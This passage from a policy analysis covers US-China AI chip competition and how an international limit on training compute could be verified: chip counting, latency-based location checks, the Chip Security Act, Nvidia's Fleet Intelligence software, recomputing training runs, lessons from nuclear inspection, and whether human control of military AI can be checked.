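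So far, then, denial has left China with less compute and a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

The best evidence will be which chips Chinese companies choose when neither government stops them. They can still rent Nvidia chips abroad below the November rule's threshold, and Huawei can offer its own chips in the same countries. A shift to Huawei's Ascend chips there would show that the protected market has produced a real competitor, as critics of the bans predicted. If Chinese companies keep choosing Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market still depends on Beijing's directives.

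Beijing's import limits will provide a second test. If Beijing admits H200s in bulk whenever Chinese supply falls short, its pursuit of self-reliance is mainly insurance against American bans, and a reliable American supplier might win customers back. If it keeps H200s out while Chinese companies wait for chips, it values independence enough to accept less compute, and looser American export controls would not have changed its course. The price of an H200 server in mainland China will help show how severe the shortage is.

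Huawei has also published plans to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, with a TPP of about 16,000, roughly what Nvidia's H100 offered in 2022. If Huawei delivers it on time and in large numbers, that would suggest it had overcome its problems with memory and yield. A delay would be harder to interpret if Congress passes the Match Act, because tighter limits on chipmaking tools would slow Huawei even if the chip bans had brought it many more customers.

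## Whether a limit on compute could be verified

A promise to limit compute is of little use to either government if it cannot tell whether the other is keeping the promise. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are computing. With existing methods, inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a large hidden data centre. It is much harder to show a rival government what the chips in a known data centre are doing without giving away the models on them, and most proposed methods exist only as designs.

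*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes these methods in detail, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. Under its scheme, each country declares its large data centres and what it runs on them, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and complete. A country trying to cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to beat, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and smaller ones could escape it.

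### Counting the chips

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors would start counting there. They would record each chip as it left the factory and follow it through the server maker and the data centre until someone destroyed it. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see only those chips, provided the identifying marks were hard to copy.

Suppose a country has declared one million H100s and secretly moves 50,000 of them, or 5%, to a hidden site. At 40% utilisation those chips perform

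50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

and complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. If a share p of the declared chips is missing, n random checks all come up clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

| Hidden chips | Share of the stock | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Random checks needed |
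|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 58 days | 14 hours | 59 |
| 8,000 | 0.8% | One year | Under four days | About 370 |
| 80 | 0.008% | 100 years | One year | About 37,000 |

A country could not safely move 5% of its declared chips if inspectors needed only 59 checks to notice. Even 8,000 missing chips would be fairly easy to detect. Checking chips would make it far harder to enforce the ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement, because 80 hidden chips could complete such a run within a year. One missing chip is also weak evidence of cheating, since chips fail and owners lose track of them. Inspectors would need more checks to tell cheating from carelessness.

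Random checks can't find chips that never entered the records. To find those, inspectors would have to compare records from different sources, such as a factory's purchases of wafers and memory, server makers' sales and data centres' electricity bills. A company can forge its own accounts, but making them match a dozen suppliers' accounts is harder.

A hidden site also needs power. With their servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s would draw about 66 megawatts, or roughly one megawatt for every 758 chips. Satellites can photograph the construction and, with infrared cameras, detect the waste heat. But a large aluminium smelter uses several times as much electricity, so a data centre disguised as heavy industry might not stand out. The owner could also build it underground or divide the chips among 50 sites of 1.3 megawatts each. Developers are getting better at training models across separate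 sites. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They add that hiding a data centre takes more contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it.

### Working out where a chip is

Most proposals for location verification rely on timing. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

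maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 km. If the other computer is in Singapore, that rules out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. A round trip of 30 milliseconds would not rule it out, because the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip often seems farther away than it is, even when nobody is cheating. Someone cheating can slow the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than fibre allows. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near its approved site, but a late reply does not show where the chip is.

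The method fails if someone copies the secret key and answers from a machine closer to the checking computer. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and inspectors then learn only that it has stopped replying. That is a useful warning, but it does not prove cheating, because many honest owners keep sensitive systems off the internet. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that lobbies for AI safety laws, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, also cites demonstrations on that chip.

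### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some checks on exported American chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few resources to follow smugglers through long supply chains. Supporters of the checks hope technology can do some of this tracking. Eight House members introduced their version of Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The bill would have required companies to build location technology into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

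The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting facilities, obtaining statements from companies, or having chips signal their location when they come online.

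A company's own statement is much weaker evidence than a signed reply from a chip, so the law's value would depend on which method the Commerce Department chose. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones. An owner who knew the date could bring diverted chips back for the audit. The text also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. If that deadline survives and the bill becomes law this winter, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

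The version headed for the defence package, which awaits a vote, seems to keep the choice of methods. It would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Nvidia's position and its software

Nvidia's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia's staff reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

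On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang testified in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software runs on the customer's servers, collects readings from the chips and sends them to an Nvidia service, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays.

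The system covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it a large trial, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. The number of chips covered also does not show how many smuggled chips the software would catch. TecnoAndroid reports that the software can cryptographically confirm that Blackwell and Rubin chips are genuine, but cannot do so for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s in the Texas smuggling case. Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement. It also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

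Foster also plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would let the US government enforce its rules as well as check compliance.

These measures all serve American export law, a narrower purpose than verifying an agreement. The bill covers chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's software is meant to support BIS audits. Under a mutual limit, Beijing would want the same information about chips in Virginia and Texas, which neither the bill nor the software would provide.

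### Finding out what the chips compute

A data centre at its declared location could still be training a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early method for checking this. Low-level software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run and have to show an inspector that the declared run could have produced those snapshots. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips.

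Inspectors could test a training record by repeating part of the work. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations, divides it into 1,000 equal segments, and stores the weights at the start and end of each segment and the data used in between. Inspectors choose ten segments at random, rerun them from the stored starting weights and check whether they reach the declared end weights. This takes 10²⁴ operations, or about a month on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer had spent a third of the chips' time on a secret project and invented a third of the segments, the inspectors would have a 98% chance of picking at least one fake. If only 5% were fake, the chance would fall to 40%.

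Inspectors might pick a fake segment of the training records and still not recognise it. Rounding differs slightly from one run to the next, so they would have to accept an approximate match. A skilled cheat might produce records that passed without having done the training, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

Another approach is to monitor the updates that chips exchange during training. Devices on the network could record random samples of this data, and inspectors would compare the samples with what the declared work should produce. Capturing all the traffic would require changes to the equipment next to the chips, while devices farther away would capture less. The data would have to be unencrypted, or the inspectors would need the key.

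A simpler method would be to use power meters, estimate how much electricity the declared work should use, and look for an excess. Inspectors could also ask why a job was taking longer than expected, since an operator might be using the extra time for something else. The estimates would be imprecise, and a 5% error in a data centre with a million chips would be as large as the hidden stock in the earlier example. Meters on individual chips would reduce the error, but covering every data centre might take millions of them.

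Security features built into the chips could in theory provide the clearest evidence. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job showing the code and data the job used. Confidential computing lets a program test encrypted data without revealing it to the tester. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to test models confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

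The features may not withstand a government's attempts to break them. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in related technologies made by Intel and AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could also get information from people, through interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and each country's own intelligence work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret project would normally involve many possible informants. But a state could choose a smaller, loyal team and watch it closely, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

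Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually combine these methods into six largely independent layers of checking. But they say that many of the technical ones "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that cheats could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their reliability is uncertain. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already called for exercises in which specialists try to defeat a proposed system as a cheating government would.

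A limit at 10²⁶ operations would therefore be much easier to check than one at 10²⁴. A rule on building large data centres would also be easier to check than a rule on what happens inside them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political will on both sides when it assesses verification methods. That is a lot to assume, because the US and Chinese governments have not yet said who would answer their AI incident channel.

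### The main obstacles

An inspector who recomputes a training run needs access to the model's weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The best solution is a shared computing site. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, so that they could trust the result. The country under inspection would guard the building and control everything that left it, so that only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could get out. Nobody has shown that such a site would be secure against two capable intelligence services.

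Military sites would be harder to verify, because even their size and purpose may be secret. The two governments could allow each other a small number of uninspected chips. Both might tolerate 1,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, although they could exceed 10²⁴ in a month. It would be hard to prove that a closed base held 1,000 chips and not 20,000. The base's electricity supply would give a rough upper limit on the number, but bases use power for many other things.

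Neither side trusts the other's hardware. Beijing suspects that American chips contain backdoors, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a certificate signed by a Huawei chip. Separate monitoring devices would reduce this problem. Engineers from both countries could agree on a simple open design, watch the factory make the devices and take apart a random sample. A power meter is much easier to examine than a processor with tens of billions of transistors. But a meter also reveals much less, and the most informative methods depend on the most complicated hardware.

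Millions of chips are already in use without any monitoring. Inspectors could trace many of them through sales records, but owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to stay silent. Some of the problem would fade with time, since old chips wear out and new ones are far more powerful. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, has about nine times the H100's total processing performance (TPP). This helps if the aim is to stop a rival from overtaking the leaders, but not if it is to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms make old chips more useful. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in two years the 50,000 hidden H100s could do in under a week what would take them 58 days today.

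Chinese chips would not appear in any American registry, so China would have to keep its own and let inspectors into the factories to check the yield, or the share of chips that work. If a factory reported a yield of 30% when the true figure was 33%, it could hide one working chip for every ten it declared. At that rate, if Chinese suppliers declared the 2.1 million high-end chips that DIGITIMES expects them to ship in 2026, they could hide about 210,000 more, with the total processing performance of between 110,000 and 160,000 H100s. To guard against this, inspectors could count the rejected chips and watch the factory destroy them. They would not need to visit many companies because production is concentrated, with Huawei expected to take more than half of the domestic market.

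There is also no organisation to carry out the inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* leaves open what powers one should have and how it should handle violations. The United States and China may not need an international body, because American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile sites directly. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years, a useful precedent for chip factories. China has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry since 1997. Doing without inspectors has worked badly before. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

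### What nuclear inspection can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and much of its practice would carry over to data centres. States declare their material, and the agency looks for anything missing or undeclared. Its inspectors check the designs of buildings during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room, and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. They can also visit at short notice, which the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act might not allow.

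A list of a country's largest data centres would help an enemy choose what to bomb, but Washington and Moscow accepted a similar risk under arms control agreements when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Host officials accompanied inspectors throughout their visits, which limited what the inspectors could learn.

The comparison does not hold for physical evidence. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, sometimes years later, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks no different afterwards. The model itself is a file, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy. DeepSeek-R1's weights would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors would have to detect the training while it was happening, which would give them 58 days in the earlier example.

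AI chips are also far more common in ordinary businesses than weapons-grade uranium, so an unexpected room of servers is less suspicious than an unexpected stock of highly enriched uranium. The servers may belong to a film studio or a bank. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods, yet Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A compute agreement would probably depend on those agencies too.

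### Could anyone check the Shenzhen understanding?

None of these methods would do much to verify what Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed about military decisions. They look for thousands of chips running for months, whereas a drone can recognise a target with a tiny fraction of one chip's power. The two governments have not explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is also unclear what Xi accepted. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that he told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a statement about AI in general.

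A missile launched on an officer's order looks the same on radar as one launched by software. They differ in what happened inside the command centre, where a foreign inspector is unlikely to be present. Even an inspector who saw a person press the button would not know whether that person had weighed the decision or routinely approved whatever the computer proposed. An army could also demonstrate a system with human approval switched on, then switch approval off in wartime by changing a setting.

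Partial evidence would still be available. Armed forces publish doctrine and instructions, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a rule requiring human approval at least gives officers something to follow. Researchers who already read PLA purchase records might notice if units asked suppliers for systems that select and attack targets without an operator. But the most sensitive orders are secret, and a written requirement does not prove that anyone follows it.

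Military exercises would reveal more. If drones went on choosing and striking targets after jamming had cut their radio links, no person could have approved each strike. The speed of the strikes could also be evidence. If five officers supervised a swarm that hit 60 targets in a minute, each officer had an average of five seconds per target. Foreign forces can sometimes observe both the effects of jamming and the speed of strikes from a distance. Either would be evidence that a government had broken a promise of human approval for every strike, but not a promise only to have a human launch the operation, which is how Bessent put it in one of his three versions.

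After an accident, a government could hand over the system's logs to show who had approved what. Doing so would reveal how its weapons work, and the other side would need a reason to believe the logs were genuine. Devices that recorded each approval in a form nobody could later alter would make the logs more credible, but both armed forces would have to install them before the accident. Neither has announced a plan to do so.
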